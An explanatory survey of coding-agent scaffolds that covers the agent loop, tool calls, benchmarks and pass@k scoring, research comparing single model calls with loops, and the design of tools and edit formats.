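# Agentic scaffolding for code generation: planning, tool use and self-revision loops around language models

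## What a coding scaffold is and how its results are scored

A coding scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around a language model that lets it work on a programming task over many calls, planning the work, running tools such as compilers and tests, and using the results to revise the code. A model and a scaffold together make up a coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of such agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

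The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on one set of bug-fixing tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant code and pasted it into the input, and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. Robbes and colleagues nevertheless name the model as the biggest contributor to an agent's performance, while Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat performance as a property of the model and scaffold together.

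### Models, tokens and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing and code, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word, sometimes part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. How a text divides into tokens affects cost and speed. Python code, for instance, contains a lot of indentation, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) added tokens for runs of spaces when they built Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that this change let them represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

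The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process in one call. Much of a scaffold's work is needed because nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software sends it again.

The simplest way to get code from a model is single-shot generation, where one call returns the final code without running or revising it. For example, the model might receive a bug report and the file that seems to contain the bug, then return a corrected file. If the cause is in another file, or the new code fails to run, this process won't detect the problem.

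A language model only produces text, but tool calls let it act through the scaffold. The scaffold adds to the input a list of available tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command, with a note on how to request each. Developers train recent models to make these requests in a fixed format, for example `{"tool": "run", "command": "python example.py"}`. As Robbes and colleagues describe it, the scaffold detects the request, runs the tool and feeds the output back to the model. The scaffold may ask a person for permission before running a sensitive command.

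### The basic loop

Put together, these pieces make a short program:

```
record = standing instructions + list of tools + task

repeat:
    input = record, shortened if it no longer fits the context window
    reply = call the model with input
    add reply to record
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop and hand over the result
    output = run the tool that reply requests
    add output to record
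    if steps or cost exceed the limit:
        stop
```

Each pass through the loop is one step, which consists of one model call, the tool calls it makes and their results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop inside Claude Code, uses the word "turn" instead. In Claude Code, the limits in the last two lines are off by default. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for production use, because an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

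OpenAI uses a real bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed task. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message is that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment", meaning that a line used the variable before it had a value. A run on this report could go as follows.

1. The first reply contains a call that runs the user's example. The same crash comes back, with the name of the file and the number of the failing line.
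2. The second reply requests that file, and the scaffold adds its text to the record. `kern` gets a value only under a certain condition, but the failing line uses it regardless.
3. The third reply requests an edit that puts the failing line under the same condition. The scaffold changes the file and confirms it.
4. The fourth reply runs the user's example again, together with the tests that SymPy already has for this function. Everything passes.
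5. The fifth reply describes the fix in a sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

The full record of these steps is called the trajectory of the attempt. The crash message in step 1 and the test results in step 4 are external feedback, meaning information that the model did not write itself. If a test had failed in step 4, the scaffold could have continued with either self-repair or resampling. Self-repair gives the model its failed code and the feedback on it, and asks for a corrected version. Resampling discards the failed attempt and generates a new one from the original task.

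Five steps is short by current standards. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, tests models on tasks from its users' real sessions. For the twelve best-scoring model settings on its mid-2026 list, average steps per run ranged from 36 to 96, and average cost per run ranged from $0.55 to $18.02.

Over a run of that length, the record grows with every step because all tool output stays in it. One large file can add thousands of tokens. When the record nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold has to cut or summarise earlier steps, which is called compaction. Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file, which the scaffold resends with every request.

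### The parts of a scaffold

Real scaffolds add a good deal to those dozen lines. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and compared them on twelve design dimensions in three layers. In plain words they are:

| Layer | Part | What the designer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Loop strategy | The order of model calls, tool runs and checks |
| | Loop driver | Whether the user, the scaffold or the model picks the next action |
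| | Control-flow implementation | How the program code realises the loop |
| Tools and environment | Tool set | Which actions a reply can request |
| | Edit format | How a reply expresses a change to a file |
| | Tool discovery | Whether the list of tools can change during a run |
| | Context retrieval | How the relevant code gets into the input |
| | Execution isolation | Where commands run, and what they could damage |
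| Resources | State management | How the scaffold stores the record |
| | Compaction | What happens when the record gets too long |
| | Model routing | Whether different models do different jobs |
| | Persistent memory | What survives from one session to the next |

The pseudocode above shows ReAct, the most common loop strategy, in which the model alternates between reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. Seven of the 13 scaffolds use it as their main structure. Rombaut found four other building blocks. In generate-test-repair, the scaffold itself runs the tests after a change and sends any failure back to the model. Plan-execute separates planning from execution, multi-attempt retry starts over after a failure, and tree search explores several continuations from the same point. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds combine more than one of these building blocks. In Aider, for example,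 the user picks the files and starts each round, but within a round the scaffold runs the checks and returns the errors to the model without user input.

The number of tools runs from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, but these counts overstate how much the scaffolds differ. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its actions lets it read, search, edit and execute code, and mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal one, provides all four through a single command-line tool. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so the taxonomy describes the options but doesn't show which work best. It also leaves out Claude Code and other products because their source is closed.

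### How the scores work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and an automatic way to grade the answers. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. An older method compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this method fails because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, and because wrong programs in their samples often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

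The score depends on hidden tests, which the system cannot see while it works. In the SymPy case, the new hidden test is one line asserting that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. OpenAI explains that each task in this benchmark has two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others pass both before and after the original developers' fix, and they catch edits that break something else. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass. During the loop, the system can write its own tests or run the project's existing ones, as in step 4 above, but it cannot run the tests that came with the original fix.

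Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. If someone changed `kernS` so that it returned the expected answer for that one input but still crashed on similar ones, the hidden test would pass. A change like this, which passes the available checks without being a correct fix, is called a plausible patch.

The pass rate is the share of benchmark tasks whose final code passes the grading tests. In an experiment in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the starting scaffold solved 21 of 36 tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%. With so few tasks, one more success raises the rate by almost three percentage points.

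Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard of mid-2026, the model GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% inside OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 78.2% inside Terminus 2, the general-purpose scaffold that accompanies the benchmark. Codex CLI scored 5.2 percentage points higher, which means it solved about 6.6% more tasks. Reports may give either figure, so readers have to check which one is used. The leaderboard gives each score a margin of roughly two points because a model's output varies between runs. A rerun, which uses the same model, scaffold and tasks, measures this chance variation.

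Some results count success within *k* attempts, written pass@k. A task then counts as solved if at least one of *k* separate attempts passes the tests. To estimate this, Chen and colleagues generate a larger number of attempts *n* for each task, count the correct ones *c*, and work out how likely a random draw of *k* attempts is to include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With ten attempts, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate based on the success rate of single attempts is biased. In this example that rate is 20%, so the estimate would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

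Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. These are pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the grading tests. A user would not get the second figure, because they would not have those tests to pick out the correct attempt. The researchers measured the difference with Codex-S, a version further trained on correct standalone functions. At least one of its hundred attempts was correct for 77.5% of the tasks. When the researchers instead chose the attempt with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, the score was 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

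Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports each score as the mean over three attempts per task, so a system that solves a task in one of them gets a third of the credit for it, whereas pass@3 would give full credit.

### The benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with Codex, consists of 164 short Python functions. The model writes the body of each function from its name and a description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests check the result. Leading models now solve nearly all of the problems, and Guo and colleagues count HumanEval among the saturated benchmarks.

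SWE-bench moved evaluation from single functions to whole projects. Its tasks are issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers of 12 Python projects on GitHub had already resolved. *UTBoost* (2025) counts 2,294 of them. The system gets the text of the issue and the entire codebase, and has to produce a patch (a set of changes to the files). SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of its tasks are still flawed. Because the main leaderboard mixes scaffolds of every type, SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" comparison for judging the models themselves.

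*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, with 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases in several programming languages. Its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. Of the tasks, 731 are public. The rest, including 276 from startups' commercial code, are private, partly to keep the solutions out of new models' training data. In the first tests by Deng, Da and colleagues, which all used the scaffold SWE-agent, the best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks, and no model solved more than 17.8% of the commercial ones.

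Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, such as compiling a program, training a small model or repairing a badly configured system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a task as an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment that is the same for everyone), a set of tests and a reference solution. The version number matters when comparing scores because the tasks have changed. Version 1.0 had 80 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks*, and version 2.0 has 89. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 repaired 28 of those 89. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis was using version 4.1, which has 66 tasks.

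When *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, the best systems scored below 65%. By October 2026, the top score on version 2.1 in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) was 87.64%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Some of the rise may come from the repaired tasks, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found a few unearned passes.

### From code completion to agents

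In 2021 the typical product was code completion. GitHub Copilot, which ran on a version of Codex, suggested the next lines, and the programmer did all the running and fixing. Loops arrived in 2023 with ReAct, by Yao and colleagues, and Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, in which the model writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. Rombaut treats both papers as the groundwork for later scaffolds. In 2024 SWE-agent applied the loop to whole repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history. It resolved 12.5% of SWE-bench, and its developers showed that changing the design of the tools can change the score of the same model. Coding agents became everyday products in the first half of 2025. From about then, developers also trained models for this way of working with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a passed test. Guo and colleagues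 describe planning, tool use and recovery from errors as behaviors increasingly built into the model itself. Many early studies had compared scaffolds that ran on different models, so it was unclear whether the scaffold or the model caused the difference in scores. In 2026 controlled comparisons, which change the scaffold and keep the model fixed, became common enough that Artificial Analysis gives them a separate section.

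## When a single model call is enough and when a loop helps

Unlike a single call, a loop can fetch files missing from the prompt, observe what happens when code runs, and try again after a failure. In the SymPy bug described above, the early steps reproduced the crash and fetched the file with the faulty line. A single call would have had the same information if the user had pasted that file and the error message into the prompt, but it could not have run the tests on its own fix.

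More attempts help little without new information. In one test in *NKI-Agent* (2026), which covers code for a specialised AI chip, a model solved 15% of the tasks in one call and the same 15% over several turns without tools. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0% to 63.3%.

Most of the tokens a loop processes are repeated input, because each step sends the record of earlier steps to the model again. If the instructions and the task take 5,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000, the twentieth call has an input of 24,000 tokens, but the twenty calls together process 290,000. Providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. A loop can also fail in ways a single call can't, by running out of steps before it submits anything or by breaking code that was already correct.

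### The whole repository in one prompt

In a bug-fixing benchmark, the entire codebase is available from the start, so a model with a large enough context window could in principle read it all at once and skip the exploration. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a two-million-token context window. Only 21% of the tasks had a codebase that fitted, but removing tests, comments, documentation and files in other languages raised the share to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked files by relevance using only the issue and the directory listing, and the researchers filled the prompt from the top of that list. This rarely left out a file that the fix needed. The researchers then prompted the model to restate the relevant code and reason step by step before writing its patch.

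Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38.0% of the tasks with the long prompt. In Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates the code, writes patches and tests them, it solved 32.0% after the researchers adapted the pipeline to the model, and 11.0% without the adaptation. In CodeAct, the loop inside the open-source scaffold OpenHands, it solved 18.8% with a limit of 60 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% with the long prompt, 47.8% in Agentless and 46.4% in CodeAct.

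The 38.0% and 50.8% scores are not purely single-shot, because the model wrote eight patches for each task and the system picked one by running tests and taking a majority vote. Agentless also selected among patches this way, but CodeAct submitted only one. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the selection and scored single patches on a random 100 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well without any code being run, which is the stronger evidence for the long prompt. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Without the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32% to 9%.

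A loop still gave the best result in the comparison, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving 58.0% of tasks in CodeAct. Claude codes better than Gemini 1.5 Pro but has a smaller context window. When Gemini chose six files and Claude wrote the fix from those alone, they solved 48.6%. The long prompt cost about $2.60 per task, against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Jiang and colleagues estimate that reusing the stored codebase across questions would cut the long prompt's cost to about $0.73.

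### The right files and still no fix

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, got nearly the opposite result on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. They filled a prompt to 64,000 tokens with code that a keyword search ranked as relevant, and made sure it included every file changed by the original fix. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, solved none of the tasks in one call. In mini-SWE-agent, where it had to find the files itself, it solved 31%. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% in one call, but they did not run it in mini-SWE-agent, so only GPT-5-nano gives a direct comparison.

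Many of the patches could not be applied, whether or not the idea behind them was right. Some changed files that did not exist in the repository, and others had wrong line numbers. A patch in the usual "diff" format has a header for each block of changes, giving where the block starts and how many lines it covers, and the patch cannot be applied if the header does not match the block. The long-prompt experiment of 2025 used a more forgiving format, in which the model quotes the old code and writes its replacement without counting lines. Some of the gap between 0% and 38% may therefore come from the format, but neither experiment separates the effect of the format from that of the model's strength.

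Raju and colleagues found that the records of their runs mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and they conclude that scaffolds succeed by breaking a task into short steps. Failed runs tended to have longer records than successful ones. Long records may confuse the model, or hard tasks may just take longer, and the researchers leave the question open.

### A scaffold that lowered the score

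On some tasks, a scaffold makes results worse. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, removed single methods from Django, a Python web framework, and asked models to write them back. Half of the 359 methods were no more than four lines long. In the single-call version, the prompt contained a description of the method and the whole source file around the gap. In the scaffold version, SWE-agent received the description and the file's path, and had to open the file itself. The SWE-agent-LM models in the table are the Qwen models further trained on records of bug-fixing runs.

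| Model | One call | SWE-agent, 10 steps | SWE-agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% | not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% | not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% | 63.5% |

SWE-agent-LM-32B needed 75 steps to come close to its single-call score. Its rise from 39.6% to 63.5% with more steps suggests that it often ran out of steps in the short runs. The smaller SWE-agent-LM-7B was the exception and scored better in the scaffold than in a single call. But much of its drop to 5.9% in a single call occurred because, after training on agent runs, it wrapped its answers in markup that the grader could not read.

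These are small models by current standards. Stronger models did well on the same methods in a single call. GPT-5 scored 84.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 86.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.0%. Shibaev and colleagues did not run those three in a scaffold, so a loop might have fixed some of the remaining failures.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the model was given the relevant code or had to find it. In the Django experiment, the single call received the file, while the agent had to use some of its ten steps to fetch it. Finding code is a large part of the work in agent loops. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long proposals for changes to large software systems, it took 60.4% of the steps in the first round of work and 44.2% during repair.

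A fairer test gives the single call and the loop access to the same material. In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) emptied the functions in one Python file of a project, asked the model to rebuild the file, and tested whether it worked as the rest of the project uses it. One version put all the remaining files and documentation into a single prompt, 71,000 tokens on average. The other let the model explore the same files through shell commands. GPT-5 mini rebuilt 33.4% of the 366 files perfectly from the prompt and 31.2% by exploring. For Qwen3-Coder-30B the figures were 25.3% and 25.8%, and for Devstral Small 21.8% and 23.8%. The larger a model's context window, the better the single prompt did relative to exploring, but differences of about two points could easily be chance, and three models is a small sample.

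A loop helps more when the project is too large for the model's context window. On a version of the benchmark with up to 338,000 tokens of context, 39% of Devstral's single calls failed because the prompt was too long. Its files passed 13.7% of their tests on average, against 33.7% when it explored. GPT-5 mini, which could fit the full prompt in its window, scored 55.9% with that prompt and 54.5% by exploring. When Hong and colleagues added tools that list which other files call the missing code, exploration beat the full prompt for all three models. With these tools, GPT-5 mini rebuilt 38.8% of the files in the original set, more than the larger GPT-5 did from the full prompt (37.6%). The benefit of a loop therefore depends on how well its tools help the model find the relevant code.

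Model strength is the second cause. With identical prompts and no selection of patches, the models that Jiang and colleagues tested scored from 15% (MiniMax-Text-01) to 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). GPT-5-nano's failure at 64,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of what a large model can do with a prompt of that length. In the SWE-agent loop, the untrained Qwen models scored close to zero although they could write the code, while the versions trained on agent runs did far better.

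The step limit also matters. Leading models average 36 or more steps on Cursor's real-world tasks, so a limit of ten is very low. Some models use few steps even when allowed many. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild whole programs from scratch, GPT 5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all of its code in one turn, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868. A strong model in a loop can therefore work almost as it would in a single call, in which case the loop adds little cost.

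### Missing knowledge and errors that only running reveals

Sometimes a model has all the code but lacks facts about the language it is written in. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on PHITS, a program that simulates how radiation passes through matter. Its input language is old and idiosyncratic, and little about it is on the public web. When the model only had to change an existing input file, for example to use a different beam energy, it solved 62 of 65 tasks in one call without documentation, because it could see how the language worked from the valid file.

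Writing an input file from a plain description was different. A task counted as solved if the simulation ran and its results closely matched the output of a reference file.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Solved, of 86 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One call, task description only | 0 | $0.01 |
| One call with the PHITS manual | 28 | $0.18 |
| One call with the manual and a catalog of syntax rules | 49 | $0.20 |
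| Custom scaffold, at most five repairs, same documents | 57 | $0.13 |
| Codex CLI, no step limit, same documents | 63 | $0.82 |

Adding documentation to a single call raised the number of tasks solved from 0 to 49, and the best loop, Codex CLI, solved 63. Codex CLI also used more reasoning effort, and a single call with that setting raised solved 52, which cuts the loop's advantage to 11 tasks. Each result comes from one run. The custom scaffold cost less than a single call with the same documents because it looked up passages as needed, while the single call included the whole manual.

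Running the simulation let the scaffold fix errors that produced an error message, but it missed most of the others. Of the 37 tasks that a single call with both documents failed, 23 failed because the simulation did not run. The custom scaffold had only four such failures, but another 25 of its simulations ran without an error message and gave wrong results, usually because the model had told PHITS to record the wrong quantity or report it in the wrong units. The scaffold also failed four tasks that the single call had solved, because it edited correct parts of the file while dealing with an unrelated warning.

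Newer models show the same split on Office documents. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Microsoft Research, uses 200 practical tasks from China's national computer exam that involve editing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The score is the average share of exam points earned, so partly correct work counts. GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6% when each wrote one program in a single call. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% inside Codex, and Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% inside Claude Code. The single-call programs ran without error on 57% and 62% of the tasks, compared with 98% to 99% for the agents, so much of what the agents still got wrong was code that ran but made the wrong change. The agents also had access to Office automation that the single calls lacked, and nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from that rather than from the loop.

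Programming contests are at the other end, since the problem statement contains everything the model needs. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems from five contests in late 2025 with no tools and no second turn. That is a pass@8 score, so the rate for one attempt would be lower. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives a cleaner estimate of what running code adds. Its system of many cooperating agents solved 213 of 222 problems from the contest site Codeforces without running any code, and 218 when it could run code. The increase is small, but it covers more than half of the nine problems that were left. The system makes many model calls in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether one call would be enough.

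### What to put in the prompt

Whether or not there is a loop, a few specific facts can help more than a large amount of code. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave SWE-agent correct information it would normally have to find itself, and measured how many more bugs and feature requests it then solved. A test that reproduces the problem helped most. The chain of function calls leading to the fault and the functions needed for the fix generally came next, followed by the exact place to edit. The existing tests that must keep passing helped least. With all five, the agent solved at least 97% of the tasks for every combination of model and benchmark tried.

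The reproducing test is valuable mainly because it makes the request precise. Replacing the test with a written description of what the code had to do reduced its contribution by only 4%. A person who knows the requirement can write that description into any prompt. Agents are much worse at working out the requirement, and the reproduction tests they wrote covered the whole problem in only 20.5% of cases.

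General background does not have the same effect. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that standing project notes, such as `AGENTS.md`, raised the cost and the number of steps for four agents without significantly changing the success rate. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which a description of the repository did not help them avoid.

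### Choosing between one call and a loop

A single call is a good choice when the prompt's author can identify the relevant code, that code fits easily in the context window, and the model knows the language or can be given its documentation in the same prompt. Writing a short method in a known file or changing a setting in a valid input file meets these conditions. The model should return a whole function, or the old code with its replacement, because models make mistakes with line numbers.

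A loop helps when nobody knows which files are involved, when the project is too big for the prompt, or when the code depends on behavior that isn't documented but can be learned by running it. The agent needs tools that can find the right code and enough steps to use them. In the Django experiment, ten steps were too few even for methods of a few lines. Any files and requirements that the user already knows belong in the first prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. If the likely mistakes produce no error message, more steps will not find them, and the effort is better spent on documentation, worked examples or a stricter check of the result.

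For the many tasks that fall in between, a reasonable approach is to try one call, run the result, and start a loop only if it fails. The PHITS figures give a rough idea of the saving. One call with both documents cost $0.20 per task, and 23 of the 86 results did not run. Sending only those 23 tasks to Codex CLI would bring the average cost to about $0.42 per task, about half the $0.82 for using it on every task, if the failed tasks cost no more than average. But another 14 results ran and were wrong, and a check only for crashes would have accepted them.

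## Designing the loop and the tools the model can call

Many scaffolds give the model typed tools for common tasks. A typed tool has a name, a fixed set of arguments and a description, and the scaffold's own code carries out the request. To see lines 40 to 80 of `solver.py`, the model requests `read_file` with the path, the first line and the number of lines. In a scaffold that offers only a shell (the operating system's command line), the model can get the same text with `sed -n '40,80p' solver.py`.

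A typed tool lets the scaffold check a request before acting on it, but its description lengthens the input to every model call. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the standing instructions and tool definitions together at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode, which both have typed tools, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. Scaffolds with typed tools usually keep the shell as well, because the model needs a way to run tests, so the designer mostly has to decide whether to add other tools.

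The idea of designing tools specifically for models goes back to SWE-agent in 2024, whose developers called their set of commands an agent-computer interface. These commands added 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench compared with a plain shell, according to Yang, Yu and Desell's *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). The same project later released mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of code and has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Models had improved a great deal in between, so the later score doesn't refute the earlier experiment, but it suggests that some models no longer need special commands.

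### Typed tools against the shell alone

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaffold with a fixed loop and varies its planning, tools and handling of a long record. The study ran the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). Most of the study's 176 settings vary how the scaffold shortens the record. Eight pairs of settings, one for each model on each benchmark, compare seven typed tools plus a shell with the shell alone.

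| Model | SWE-bench Verified, typed tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, typed tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
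| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The dollar figures are averages per task. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once. On Terminal-Bench, with only 89 tasks, the 30B model's drop was the only statistically significant difference.

The trajectories explain most of the pattern. Without typed tools, the 30B model kept requesting them out of habit from its training, and the scaffold could not turn those requests into actions. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a request, and the average run shrank from 71 steps to 15. The low score therefore reflects the mismatch between the tools the model requested and those the scaffold supported at least as much as a poor grasp of shell commands.

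With the shell alone, the 550B model did more with each command than it did with typed tools. It made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified, and its largest edit to a file had a median of 54 lines instead of 18. It also went back to files it had already edited 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. With typed tools, it split one piece of work into several small requests, each of which sent the whole record again.

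Mistral's results depended on the kind of task. Without typed tools, 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it edited any file, compared with 1.2% with them. Terminal-Bench tasks consist largely of shell commands, and Mistral used the shell for 71.9% of its actions there even when typed tools were available.

Besides having different tools, the shell-only version lacked the scaffold's checks on edits and had different instructions. The results therefore show how much the whole package helps a model, but not which part helped.

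### Similar pass rates, different reliability and cost

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) varied only how tools presented a model's abilities, keeping the abilities themselves as equal as possible. Three models each attempted 65 GitHub issues ten times under each of six designs, for a total of 11,700 runs. One design had only a shell, and another added four simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files. The others let the model search in plain language, write Python instead of calling tools, or record its hypotheses or notes.

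For any one model, the share of solved tasks was similar under all six. How reliably a model repeated its successes varied more. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If a model solves a task in nine attempts out of ten, pass^9 for that task is 10%, because only one of the ten groups of nine attempts contains no failure.

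| Model | Operations per shell command | pass^9, shell only | pass^9, with simple tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.15 | 2.0% | 9.4% | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 26.6% | 28.0% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 25.2% | 28.3% | +20% |

Qwen gained most because it made the most mistakes with the shell, 3.11 per run, against 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Claude. With the simple tools, its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Kimi and Claude already packed several operations into one shell command, and the simple tools spread that work over more steps.

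Having the models write Python cut the average run from 77 steps to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Claude, because one script can search, edit and run a check. But the design with the shortest runs was also the least dependable for Qwen, the weakest model, whose pass^9 fell to 0.2%. With plain-language search, all three models found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones. The tools for recording notes and hypotheses made little difference, since the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have done anyway.

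In products with stronger models, too, the choice of tools affects cost more than pass rate. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex CLI with their normal tools, with shell-based editing, and with a single tool that executes code. Pass rates stayed within three percentage points. On computing tasks, the code-only version of Claude Code cost 24.6% less than the cheapest alternative. On SWE-bench tasks it cost 14.4% more, though that difference could be chance and came mostly from failed runs, while the code-only version of Codex saved 19.9%. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, removing different tools. It solved 35 or 36 with all its tools, 36 and 37 without the editing tools, and 34 without the shell, which left it unable to run code.

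A shell is a reasonable starting point for a strong model, and typed tools need to improve results enough to justify adding them. For a small model, reading a few dozen shell-only trajectories first is useful. Frequent syntax errors, broken edits or requests for tools that don't exist are signs that typed tools will help.

### How the model expresses an edit

Editing deserves more care than reading, because a misplaced edit can damage working code. In exact-string replacement, which many typed edit tools use, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new:

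```
edit_file(
    path     = "shapes.py",
    old_text = "return width + height",
    new_text = "return width * height"
)
```

A search-and-replace edit quotes the text to be changed, and it fails if the quotation differs from the file by even one space. If the quoted text occurs in two functions, the tool has to reject the edit or choose one of the matches without knowing which is right. A unified diff marks removed and added lines, surrounds them with unchanged ones, and gives line counts. A line-range edit gives only the position of the text to replace, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". The model can also write out the whole file again, which avoids having to locate the edit, but it must then copy every unchanged line correctly.

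*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested what happens when a file has changed since the model read it. This is common in a loop, where inserting one line makes every later line number wrong. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, then shifted or re-indented the code before applying them.

| Edit format | Correct, unchanged file | Correct, changed file | Wrong without an error, changed file |
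|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Replacement, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Replacement, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

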